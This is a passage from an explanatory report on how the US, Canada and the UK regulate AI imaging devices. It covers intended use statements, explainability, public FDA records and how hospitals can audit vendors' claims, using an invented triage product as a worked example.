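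The experiments with clinicians support the condition well, because clinicians often followed wrong advice even when the explanation should have made them suspicious. If regulators required an explanation for every finding, many makers would probably add a heatmap whether or not it was accurate. The requirement would also conflict with the US rule that stops triage software from marking the scan.

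*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, MHRA's account of a meeting on 18 March 2025, raises some of the same concerns, though MHRA says the account is not its formal policy. Citing earlier MHRA work, the account warns that explanation methods often give the user another layer to interpret without showing how the model works, which can increase the risk of human error. Delegates from the NHS, industry, government and universities also thought that too much explanation could reduce a user's confidence.

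The main argument against the condition is that it rewards opacity, because a maker can choose a model that nobody can interpret and then say that no logic is available. The workshop report calls it a "myth" that interpretability must reduce accuracy, because a simpler model may perform just as well. The maker may therefore have had an interpretable alternative. Delegates also feared that clinicians would trust unexplained software blindly, and that regulators who can't see how an algorithm works can't predict its failures.

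Satisfying regulators is a weak reason to show explanations to clinicians, since a maker can describe the algorithm to FDA without showing anything on the radiologist's screen. Blind trust in the algorithm is a real danger, but experiments with clinicians suggest that explanations don't reliably prevent it.

BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to risk management for machine learning devices, offers a better compromise. According to the workshop report, under this guide a maker that can't fully explain an opaque system should justify this and reduce the resulting risks in other ways. The 2024 principles would be stronger with a similar recommendation. BleedFlag's justification could read, "BleedFlag does not show why it raised an alert, because triage software may not mark the scan. A radiologist reads every scan." A buyer would then know that the maker had considered the question.

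### Auditing a cleared mammography product

The table uses the "what" list as a checklist for the intended use statement of the 2018 version of Transpara, the breast cancer software from ScreenPoint Medical. An item is "met" if the statement covers its main points, "partly met" if it covers some of them, and "absent" if it covers none. An absent item may still appear in the product's other public documents, such as the 510(k) summary or the manual. The last column shows whether the current special controls for Transpara's device type, CADe/x, require the label to include the information.

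| Item on the "what" list | What Transpara's statement contains | Mark | Required in a CADe/x label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and intended use | Disease, users and type of mammogram, but no age range | Partly met | Yes |
| Place in the workflow and effect on judgement | Used during the reading; marks and scores; not the sole basis for decisions | Met | Yes |
| Performance | No results | Absent | Yes, including by subgroup |
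| Benefits and risks | No statement of either | Absent | No separate clause |
| Development and risk management | Nothing on training data or risk controls | Absent | No separate clause |
| Logic, when available | Nothing on how the software reaches its scores | Absent | No |
| Limitations | A warning against relying on the software alone, but no known weaknesses | Partly met | Yes, for situations where it may fail |
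| Keeping the device safe over time | Nothing on monitoring or updates | Absent | No separate clause |

The statement meets one item, partly meets two and lacks five. That is reasonable for a single paragraph, and a statement that covered all eight would be too long to serve its main purpose. A hospital should check the summary and the manual for the same eight items and note where each appears.

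The last column can help a hospital decide what to ask for when buying a device. If the manual has no subgroup results, the hospital can cite a binding rule. The general rule for prescription devices also requires the labelling to include hazards. But the CADe/x rule has no labelling clause on training data or monitoring, so a hospital that wants those details may have to require them in the contract.

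The rating for logic is the most debatable. Someone could argue that Transpara's marks partly explain its overall score, but the statement doesn't say whether the score depends on the marked areas, so the table doesn't count them as an explanation. The logic is expected only "when available", and an outsider can't tell whether ScreenPoint had no usable explanation or chose not to describe one, so this item is almost impossible to fail.

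### Canada's 2025 guidance

Canada has turned many of these ideas into more detailed advice for makers applying to sell a device. Health Canada published its *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) on 5 February, according to Fasken's *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). BLG's *Health Canada’s evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) explains that the guidance is the final version of a draft from August 2023. FDA's guidance on the subject is still a draft.

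According to Compliance & Risks, a regulatory information company, Health Canada wants an application to describe several things, including the intended use, indications, contraindications, labelling, clinical validation, risk management and data selection. Health Canada also encourages makers to describe how they trained and tuned the model and how they will monitor it after sale. As in the United States, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan.

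An explanation of individual findings is not on that list. Health Canada makes a more general case for transparency. Before the final version appeared, RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quoted the agency's Lamoureux as saying that transparency reduces risk by "making sure that the user knows what they're doing" and also builds trust. A clear manual could reduce risk and build trust even if the device provided no heatmap.

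Health Canada's guidance doesn't bind makers or create new obligations, according to RegDesk's *Health Canada Pre-market Guidance for ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The binding rules are in Canada's Food and Drugs Act and Medical Devices Regulations. The regulations require a licence application to describe the medical conditions, purposes and uses for which the maker sells the device. The maker of BleedFlag therefore has to tell Health Canada what the product is for, but it could depart from the guidance when describing the training data if it can show safety and effectiveness another way.

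Makers should be able to reuse much of their work for an FDA application. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI-enabled medical devices* says that the two agencies' guidance overlaps and that makers can expect to submit similar information to both.

### How the UK defines intended purpose

UK law uses the term "intended purpose", which MHRA treats as interchangeable with "intended use". MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) quotes the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which define the term by the information the manufacturer supplies in the labelling, instructions and promotional materials. MHRA reads those materials as an objective observer would and also considers technical documents such as the clinical evaluation.

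FDA can draw on a wider range of evidence, including a salesperson's spoken remark that a hospital's night staff can skip unflagged scans. Such a remark may not count under the UK definition, although a sales brochure with the same advice would.

MHRA divides the statement into four elements:

1. **Structure and function:** the inputs, outputs, medical condition, place in the clinical pathway and action the user should take.
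2. **Population:** the patients the device is for, and those it is not for.
3. **User:** their role and any qualifications, training or experience they need.
4. **Environment:** the physical setting and the computer systems the software depends on.

If a maker doesn't fully specify the population, the MHRA assumes the largest one possible unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the maker needs evidence for all of it. If BleedFlag's statement gave no age range, its maker would need either to provide data on children or to exclude them. The UK approach is better for hospitals than the looser US rule on 510(k) summaries because a maker that uses vague wording has to provide more evidence.

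MHRA's example of the problem is software that monitors eye disease in "patients with diabetes", although its developers trained it only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. MHRA wants the statement to give those limits and exclude people with type 1. Its improved version specifies trained users, the compatible scanners, the ages and the type of diabetes. It also includes minimum performance figures of 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity, while Transpara's US statement has no equivalent. However, the improved version does not explicitly exclude type 1 diabetes, even though MHRA had just asked for that.

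Another of MHRA's invented cases concerns ultrasound software to help general practitioners find gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. The statement was clear, but the evidence didn't match it. Specialist radiographers had taken the images at one specialist centre with one type of scanner. The patients were aged 43 to 79, and over 80% were women. The maker had to run a new study with general practitioners and change the age range to 45 to 75, which delayed the product by two years. It then planned a further study to add younger adults.

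MHRA also warns about products that bundle unrelated functions. Its example is software that calculates the risks of sepsis and cardiac arrest from patient records, with the modules sold together as one triage product. The maker needs evidence for every module. By the same reasoning, a maker that brought an abdominal CT product covering ten findings to the UK should expect to need evidence for all ten.

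The word "must" appears throughout the MHRA guidance, which makes it hard to separate law from advice. Manufacturers are legally bound by the definition of intended purpose and by the essential requirements on safety, performance and information for users. The four-part format is MHRA's advice on meeting them. Ignoring it is still risky, because MHRA regards a poorly defined intended purpose as a potentially serious failure to meet the requirements.

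A UK hospital may also find it harder to obtain the statement, which in the United States normally appears in the public 510(k) file. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* says that the statement is part of the manufacturer's technical documentation and that the MHRA encourages manufacturers to publish it.

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
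| Binding law | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, regulations and special controls | Food and Drugs Act and Medical Devices Regulations | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 |
| Main nonbinding guidance | January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices | February 2025 guidance on machine learning devices | March 2023 guidance on intended purpose |
| Intended use | FDA considers the maker's words, the design and the circumstances of sale | The application describes conditions, purposes and uses; guidance adds contraindications | MHRA considers the maker's materials and assumes the widest population if the maker sets no limit |
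| Explaining a finding | The law does not require it; the draft recommends explaining any display the product has | The guidance is nonbinding and cannot require it | The 2002 regulations do not address it |

MHRA discussed intended purpose again at a workshop on 5 February 2026, but only for products based on large language models. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is also not a policy document, reports delegates' view that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" isn't enough to keep a product outside device law. They thought that whether the law applies should depend on what the product does and the risks it poses, which resembles FDA's use of design as evidence. They also preferred technical barriers to written warnings. BleedFlag could, for example, block analysis of scans of patients under 18, which would be harder to overlook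 than a line in the manual.

### What the AI Airlock trials found about explanations

The workshops were part of the AI Airlock, MHRA's regulatory sandbox, in which makers test products with the regulator to find out where current rules fall short. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers the pilot, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. Of 40 applicants, five took part and four finished. The report says that the 2002 regulations don't address explainability, transparency or interpretability, and that current guidance doesn't specify them well enough.

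None of the four projects tested an explanation for software that reads images. OncoFlow, the most relevant, extracts facts from cancer patients' medical reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. Its developers compared methods on 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients. A system of text rules written by hand, whose workings anyone could follow, performed poorly, while language models extracted the relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy.

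At least for this task, the result counts against the workshop's claim that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth. But handwritten rules are a weak alternative to a language model, and the trial doesn't show whether an interpretable model could read images about as accurately as an opaque one.

OncoFlow's developers also tried SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP considers the order in which the model could receive each fact and averages the change that the fact makes. Suppose a model scores a treatment at 0.2 with no facts, 0.4 with tumour size alone, 0.5 with lymph node status alone and 0.9 with both:

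size = ½ × [(0.4 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.3

lymph nodes = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.4)] = 0.4

The two shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. A clinician could easily misread them, because size has a share of 0.3, but knowing the size alone raises the score by only 0.2. The extra 0.1 is half of the additional effect that the two facts have together. Delegates at the March 2025 workshop similarly complained that methods such as SHAP themselves need to be explained.

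The developers then surveyed 16 clinicians. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as "extremely important", and only one would accept a recommendation without any reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the inputs and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning and three were content with a brief summary. Nobody wanted the software to hide its uncertainty. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 12 of 16 runs from about 51% to 90%. The survey measured what clinicians want, which can differ from what helps them make better decisions.

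Another Airlock project, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers medical questions from official guidelines. Testing with clinicians found no definite level of explanation that earns trust. The amount needed seemed to vary with the clinician's knowledge, familiarity with the patient and comfort with digital tools. This supports a layered display that gives a short reason first and more detail on request. Delegates at the March 2025 workshop also favoured this approach.

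The pilot also found a pattern of over-reliance on AI at one of the two hospital sites where the company Newton's Tree monitored its use. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience contributed. The MHRA notes that existing usability standards don't fully address such problems, including over-reliance that explanations encourage. An explanation can therefore reduce some risks while creating another that the maker has to control.

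The pilot report recommends that MHRA set out high-level expectations for explainability, with examples for different users. Delegates suggested a standard template for written explainability statements, which would make products easier to compare. A second phase of the Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*.

### The UK commission and reliance on FDA

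MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. It published its proposals a year later, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) gives the main ones:

- Staged authorization, in which new models start under close supervision and earn wider permission by performing well.
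- Monitoring throughout a device's working life.
- A public search tool for safety information on specific AI devices, including adverse incidents.
- Stronger enforcement powers for MHRA.

The commission also wants a proportionate way to tell patients when AI is involved in their care. This would reinforce the part of the 2024 principles that names patients as an audience. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the proposals also include better transparency for device users and fines for makers that break the law.

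None of these headline proposals would require software to explain each finding. That fits what 78 members of the public told researchers from the Health Foundation, a health charity, in workshops. Accuracy was their top priority, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI.

The UK government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October 2026, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Acceptance doesn't change the law by itself, so makers must still follow the 2002 regulations as amended.

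For now, FDA-cleared devices must still meet the UK's own market requirements. techUK, a technology trade association, reports that Great Britain accepts devices with the UK's UKCA mark or the European CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. MHRA's 2030 strategy includes plans to expand its routes for relying on or recognizing decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including FDA.

How much this helps makers of imaging AI will depend on whether MHRA accepts 510(k) clearances, since nearly all of FDA's AI devices came through that route. The predicate behind a clearance may never have been sold in the UK. The intended use statement might also need changes. BleedFlag's narrow version would need few, because it already specifies adults in emergency departments. Transpara's 2018 statement gives no age range, so under the 2023 guidance MHRA could read it as covering screening patients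 of any age.

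## Checking a product against its public FDA record

FDA publishes its device decisions in free, searchable databases, so a hospital can check much of what a seller tells it about an imaging product. The check has six steps: finding the product, confirming the version, reading the indications, tracing the predicate, listing the test data, and comparing all of this with the maker's brochure. Several research teams have reviewed hundreds of these records, and their counts show which facts a buyer will usually have to request from the maker.

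### Finding the product and its version

The quickest place to start is FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which gives each product's name, company and submission number. Submission numbers start with K for a 510(k), DEN for a De Novo request and P for a premarket approval. The first two digits give the year, so K181704, the number for the early version of Transpara, dates from 2018.

A product that isn't on the list may still have a clearance. FDA updated the list in July 2025 for the first time since September 2024, though the same information was always available in its databases (Lenz, 2025, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). The update added 211 devices (Carey, *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*). Anyone who checked only the list in June 2025 would have found none of them. Searching the 510(k) database by company name avoids this problem.

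The database entry also gives a three-letter product code for the device type. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones: QAS and QFM for triage, MYN for detection, POK for diagnosis, and QDQ and QBS for detection with diagnosis. General image-processing software usually has the code LLZ or QIH. If a salesperson says BleedFlag diagnoses bleeds but its code is QAS, a triage code, the buyer can spot the discrepancy before opening the summary.

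Makers often keep the same product name across several clearances. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identified 69 AI products for triage, detection or diagnosis as of June 2022, and eight of them were improved versions resubmitted under the same name. What is cleared can differ substantially between versions. For example, Transpara's 2018 clearance doesn't cover tomosynthesis, but later ones do. The buyer should ask the seller to state the exact version and its submission number in writing.

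Some versions have no FDA record of their own because the maker released them under a predetermined change control plan. For BleedFlag 1.1, the public summary would still describe version 1.0, which caught far fewer small bleeds, so the hospital needs the maker's version history as well as the FDA record.

### Reading the indications and tracing the predicate

The clearance covers only the device's indications for use, so the buyer should copy them out and compare each part, including the patient population and the place in the workflow, with how the hospital plans to use the device.

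The 510(k) summary also names the predicate. The buyer can look up the predicate's own record, find the device it was compared with, and continue back to the first device in the chain. Youssef and colleagues did this for 98 triage, detection and diagnosis products cleared by October 2023. All 67 triage products led back to one De Novo product from Viz.ai. The 25 products for diagnosis, with or without detection, led back to either QuantX, which assesses breast lesions, or OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones.

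In 2018, FDA found Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, substantially equivalent to its predicate, OsteoDetect, which looks for fractures. Transpara then became the most common predicate for later breast products. EchoGo Pro looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound, and its predicate was Koios DS for Breast, which assesses breast lesions on ultrasound. Youssef and colleagues counted ten products whose clinical function didn't match their predicate's, including six of the eight diagnosis (CADx) products.

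Youssef and colleagues argue that such pairs of products and predicates are far from equivalent in diagnostic function. They are right, but this doesn't mean FDA broke its rules. The combined detection-and-diagnosis type covers both fractures and lesions, and its special controls require the maker to test the new product on its own task. EchoGo Pro's clearance is harder to explain, since the CADx type covers only lesions suspicious for cancer. In either case, the buyer learns nothing about accuracy from a distant predicate and has to rely on the test data.

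### Listing the test data

The buyer should list what the summary contains about testing and write "not stated" beside anything missing. There will probably be many gaps, and the buyer can then ask the maker about them.

A 2025 study of benefit and risk reporting covered all 691 AI devices that FDA had listed as cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. Six researchers extracted the study design, results and safety information from the public summaries, then linked each device to FDA's databases of adverse events and recalls. Youssef and colleagues looked for details of how makers developed their algorithms, and Loganathan and colleagues recorded how makers described the AI.

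| Item | Devices for which researchers found it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI, such as deep learning | 567 of 1,016 (56%) | Loganathan and colleagues |
| Study design | 368 of 691 (53%) | Benefit and risk study |
| Sample size | 323 of 691 (47%) | Benefit and risk study |
| How the maker established the correct answers | 42 of 98 (43%) | Youssef and colleagues |
| Sensitivity | 166 of 691 (24%) | Benefit and risk study |
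| Number of study sites | 127 of 691 (18%) | Benefit and risk study |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 of 691 (4%) | Benefit and risk study |
| Instructions given to the people who annotated images | 0 of 98 | Youssef and colleagues |

A hospital can manage if the record omits the annotation instructions, but it can't interpret a sensitivity figure without knowing how the maker decided which scans were positive. Of the 42 products with any information on this, 27 had only a reference to experts, with no details of their qualifications. Seven used biopsy results, which are much harder to dispute.

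A stated sample size can also make a sensitivity estimate seem more precise than it is, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease. The median sample size in the benefit and risk study was 300. If 30 of 300 patients had the disease and the software caught 27 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%.

The adverse event and recall databases are also worth searching. The benefit and risk study found 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for 36 of the 691 devices. Makers recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times, mostly over software problems. One recall concerned low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. A clean record is only weak evidence that a device is safe, because hospitals underreport problems and may never realize that software contributed to a missed diagnosis.

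### Comparing the record with the brochure

With the record in hand, the buyer can go through the brochure claim by claim. This table uses an invented brochure for BleedFlag 1.0.

| Brochure claim | Public record | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "For patients of all ages" | Indications cover adults only | Treat use in children as outside the clearance |
| "99% sensitivity" | 89% for all bleeds, 99% for large ones | Ask for the result on small bleeds |
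| "Rules out bleeding in seconds" | The absence of an alert does not rule out a bleed | Ask the maker to correct the claim |
| "Shows why it raised each alert" | Triage product with no marks on the scan | Ask which clearance covers the display |
| "Saves lives" | Results on accuracy and time to review only | Ask for a trial that measured deaths |

The first, third and fourth claims conflict with the clearance. The second is misleading because it leaves out the hardest cases. The last may be true, but the maker would need evidence that isn't in the record.

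Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 510(k) clearances from November 2021 to March 2022 and selected 119 devices with significant software components. For each one, they checked whether the maker's marketing and the public summary agreed about the use of AI.

| Result | All devices | Radiology devices |
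|---|---|---|
| Marketing and summary agreed | 96 of 119 (81%) | 62 of 75 (83%) |
| Marketing hinted at AI with words such as "smart"; summary did not mention it | 8 (7%) | 3 (4%) |
| Marketing claimed AI or used AI-related terms; summary did not mention it | 15 (13%) | 10 (13%) |

One of the 15 was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its maker advertised "cutting-edge AI", while the summary mentioned an algorithm but not AI. This could mean the maker exaggerated, or that it wrote a vague summary of a product that does use AI. FDA's list can't show which is true because FDA compiles it partly by searching the same summaries for AI-related terms. In *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech*, Aphinyanaphongs told AuntMinnie that some companies exaggerate what FDA approved, but also suggested that different people may write the marketing and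 the FDA application.

Clark and colleagues tested only whether the two documents agreed about AI. A brochure that advertised a product for children when FDA had cleared it only for adults would have passed, as long as the summary mentioned AI. Their 13% therefore doesn't estimate how often makers advertise uncleared uses.

### What the full label adds and how to ask for it

Carey reports that FDA releases documents such as summaries of safety and effectiveness, but not most of what applicants submit. Delfino and colleagues write that the labelling typically includes a summary of the premarket validation, so a reader can check the user manual next. If BleedFlag's public summary doesn't give results for small bleeds, its manual should, because the special controls require subgroup results in the labelling.

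The hospital should ask for the manual before it signs a contract, and address the request to the maker's regulatory staff as well as the salesperson. It might write:

> We are considering BleedFlag 1.1. Please send the current user manual, the version history and the 510(k) number that covers this version. We could not find test results by bleed size or scanner in the public summary. Please tell us where they appear in the labelling. If you have run a registered trial, please send its registration number and main outcome measure.

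Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that buyers should also ask for a trial's registration number and primary endpoint, and ask whether the validation population resembles their own patients and who was excluded. A test that left out pregnant women or patients who moved during the scan might produce excellent results that don't apply to those groups.

If the maker chose to provide information on request instead of writing a summary, anyone can request it. Researchers can also request records from FDA under the Freedom of Information Act, although FDA removes trade secrets first and the process can be slow. A hospital has more leverage with the maker than a researcher does because it can refuse to buy the product.

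Published papers may fill some gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 AI products, including Transpara, for transparency. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points, and the four products without scientific publications scored lowest. Searching for papers by product name is better than relying on the maker's website. Youssef and colleagues looked for papers listed on product pages and found them for 13 of 98 products (13%). The benefit and risk study searched two research databases and found papers for 272 of 691 products (39%).

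### How often summaries describe an explanation

A buyer will find even less about explanations in the public record. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) checked FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 against six principles for trustworthy AI: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. They downloaded 1,105 summaries, searched them for related keywords and excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence. Seven researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand. A summary met the explainability principle if it described interpretable outputs or showed what influenced the result, for example with a heatmap.

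| Principle | Example of evidence that counted | Summaries with evidence, of 519 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests on noisy or varied images | 299 (57.6%) |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions | 174 (33.5%) |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians | 136 (26.2%) |
| Fairness | Results by patient group | 130 (25.0%) |
| Traceability | Records of data and model versions | 43 (8.3%) |
| Explainability | Heatmaps or highlighted regions | 18 (3.5%) |

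Only five summaries used the word "explainability". The yearly share of summaries with evidence of explainability never exceeded 5.5% and was zero in 2023. No summary had evidence for all six principles, and 128 had no evidence for any of them.

Using 519 as the denominator makes reporting look better than it was. Counting the 586 excluded summaries as having no evidence would lower the share with explainability evidence from 3.5% to 1.6% and raise the share with no evidence for any principle from 25% to 65%.

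However, the 3.5% is not the share of products that show an explanation. The 2024 census of triage, detection and diagnosis products counted boxes as explanations and found them fairly common. Salih and colleagues searched for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", but not "box" or "heatmap". They also checked summaries without keywords by hand, which should have caught some of these. Many products in their sample had little reason to show an explanation, and triage software wasn't allowed to mark the image.

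In their audit, Salih and colleagues recorded whether a summary described an explanation method, but did not judge how well the maker had tested it. A buyer who sees a heatmap in a brochure will therefore probably need to ask the maker directly for any fidelity test or reader study.

### Reporting before and after 2021

FDA published an action plan for AI devices in January 2021 and the joint machine learning principles that October. The benefit and risk study compared devices cleared before 2021 with those cleared from 2021 onwards.

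| Information available | Before 2021 (437 devices) | From 2021 (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Test or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Assessment of bias between patient groups | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |

The first two rows show a clear improvement, though most of the newer devices still lacked both items. Newer products have had less time to appear in journals, which may explain part of the fall in the third row but can't explain why fewer summaries included safety results.

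The comparison also can't show the effect of the 2021 principles, because the later group includes devices cleared before the principles were published. Salih and colleagues also found mixed changes within the later period. The share of summaries with evidence of fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence of usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The odds that a summary covered at least three of the six principles barely changed from year to year (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19).

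### How many products makers tested with clinicians and patients

The share of devices that count as clinically tested depends heavily on the definition of a clinical test. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed summaries for 717 radiology devices authorized by June 2024. They found clinical testing for 208 devices (29%), testing with a human using the software for 56 (8%), prospective testing for 33 (5%), and all three for only six.

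Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports a much higher figure from another research team, which found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices (56%). That team included other specialties, but this can't explain the whole difference. About 692 of its devices were in radiology, and even if all 211 others had a clinical study, 294 of the radiology devices (42%) would still have had one. The teams probably defined clinical testing differently, so a buyer who reads "clinically tested" in a brochure should ask what testing the maker did.

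Only 8% of the products were tested with a human, partly because image-processing products make up much of the radiology total and triage software usually needs only a standalone accuracy test. But if the summary of a detection or diagnosis product mentions no evidence that clinicians read images better with it, the buyer should ask for some.

Evidence that products improve patients' health is much rarer. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues found 34 registered trials for 1,357 devices. Only three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, while 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in for patient benefit, and three measured workflow. Twelve of the 34 had posted results. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and about three-quarters had no more than 500 participants.

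The researchers took trial numbers from links on FDA's database pages, so they would have missed any trial not linked there. They also searched the medical literature using terms such as "mortality" and "readmission", which could miss a paper on cancers that appear between screening visits. But the benefit and risk study, which used the summaries themselves, also found patient outcomes for only three of its 691 devices. The true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to be more than a small share of the devices.

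### What a gap in the summary can show

All these audits are open to the objection that FDA may have received information the maker left out of the public summary. Diab and Lotter, two researchers who have developed FDA-cleared devices, argue that critics often confuse how rigorous the testing was with how much of it is public. Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that the two researchers suspect makers tested nearly all AI measurement software on clinical data, even where the summary doesn't mention it. In their experience, FDA expects test data from several hospitals that supplied no training data, with patients who represent the intended population.

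Their account rests on experience that outsiders can't check, and developers have an interest in defending the process that cleared their products. But other evidence supports the account. The special controls require subgroup results that many summaries lack, and FDA has repeatedly put applications on hold over their testing. Salih and colleagues also accept that missing evidence in a summary doesn't prove that a maker failed to meet a principle.

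The objection rules out some common readings of the audits. The benefit and risk study doesn't show that FDA cleared 96% of devices without knowing who was in the test, and the work of Youssef and colleagues doesn't show that makers annotated their images without instructions.

This objection doesn't weaken conclusions about what outsiders can learn, because a hospital comparing two brain-bleed products can't use results that only FDA has seen. It also doesn't affect the indications, the predicates or any brochure claim that conflicts with them, since all of these are public. It does little to weaken the finding on patient outcomes, because a 510(k) doesn't normally require an outcome trial, and a maker whose product had saved lives in one would have good reason to publish the result.

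Diab and Lotter also observe that makers disclose less in later 510(k)s for a modified device. If a summary gives little detail, the buyer should look up the product's earlier clearances, where the maker may have described the original test more fully. Those results apply to the older version, so the buyer still has to ask what has changed.

Diab and Lotter want FDA to require a performance checklist in every 510(k) summary, and they want a third party to run a database of test results. Salih and colleagues propose a standard section on trustworthy AI, and FDA's example model card could serve a similar purpose if it were mandatory. The checklist seems the most useful to a buyer, if makers must answer every item. A children's hospital would learn far more from the answer "Not tested in children" than from a summary that doesn't mention age.

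## Comparing the label with how a hospital uses the product

FDA reviews a product for the use described in its label. The hospital then decides which scans the software receives, who gets the alerts and what staff do when no alert appears. The clearest documented gap between label and practice concerns software that checks brain scans for large vessel occlusion, a blocked artery that causes many severe strokes.

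### FDA's letter on stroke triage software

FDA wrote to health care providers about this software on 11 April 2022. According to FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know what the products were for. FDA warned that clinicians could miss or delay a diagnosis if they used the software to make diagnostic decisions, or to check arteries it wasn't designed for. It gave them five pieces of advice:

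- A flag never replaces an imaging physician's reading.
- A scan without a flag may still show a blockage.
- The software can improve workflow when staff use it to prioritize scans.
- Every scan stays in the queue, and a physician still reads the unflagged ones.
- Clinicians should know which arteries their product covers, and check the labelling or ask the maker if they are unsure.

The letter contains no count of hospitals, incidents or injured patients, so it shows that FDA saw a misunderstanding serious enough to correct, but not how common the misuse was. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with very little time.

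In July 2023, FDA added a study to the letter without changing its advice. Kunst, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, compared two products' performance at two stroke centres with the figures in the makers' instructions. The software caught a much smaller share of blockages when the researchers included those in arteries beyond the main segments at the front of the brain, and some scans produced no result. FDA funded the study, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*.

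A later study, *Performance of Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, similarly found that the software was accurate for large blockages at the front of the brain but less accurate for those at the back and in medium-sized arteries.

These weaker areas matter because doctors now treat many blockages there. In a Houston trial of stroke software, 81 of the 243 patients who had a clot removed (33%) had the blockage somewhere other than the internal carotid artery or the M1 segment, the only two sites that Brainomix's intended use statement covers. The trial used a different product, but the figure is a rough guide to the share of treatable patients a team could overlook if it assumed that no Brainomix alert meant no blockage.

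### When nobody properly reads the unflagged scans

Suppose an emergency department scans 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a bleed inside the skull. BleedFlag has a sensitivity of 89%, so it flags 89 of the bleeds and misses 11. If staff treat every unflagged scan as normal, those 11 patients go home or wait on a ward with an untreated bleed.

Radiologists who catch 95% of bleeds would miss 5 of the 100 even if they read every scan. If they read only the flagged scans, they would miss about 4 of the 89 flagged bleeds plus the 11 unflagged ones, for a total of 15. The real difference would probably be smaller, because BleedFlag mostly misses small bleeds, which radiologists also find harder to see.

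The same software gives different results in an outpatient clinic where only 2% of patients have a bleed:

| Per 1,000 scans | Emergency department (10% have a bleed) | Outpatient clinic (2% have a bleed) |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 89 | 18 |
| Bleeds not flagged | 11 | 2 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 50% | 15% |
| Unflagged scans with a bleed | About 1 in 75 | About 1 in 400 |

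The chance that an alert is right, called the positive predictive value, comes from this formula:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the clinic, the probability that a flagged scan shows a bleed is (0.89 × 0.02) ÷ (0.89 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98), or about 15%. This assumes the software is equally accurate in both places. If the clinic's bleeds tend to be smaller, the software will be less accurate there.

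The last row of the table is higher for the clinic, where 99.8% of unflagged scans have no bleed, mainly because 98% of all scans there have no bleed. BleedFlag still misses 11% of the bleeds, so sensitivity is the more useful figure for a hospital that wants to know how many sick patients the software overlooks.

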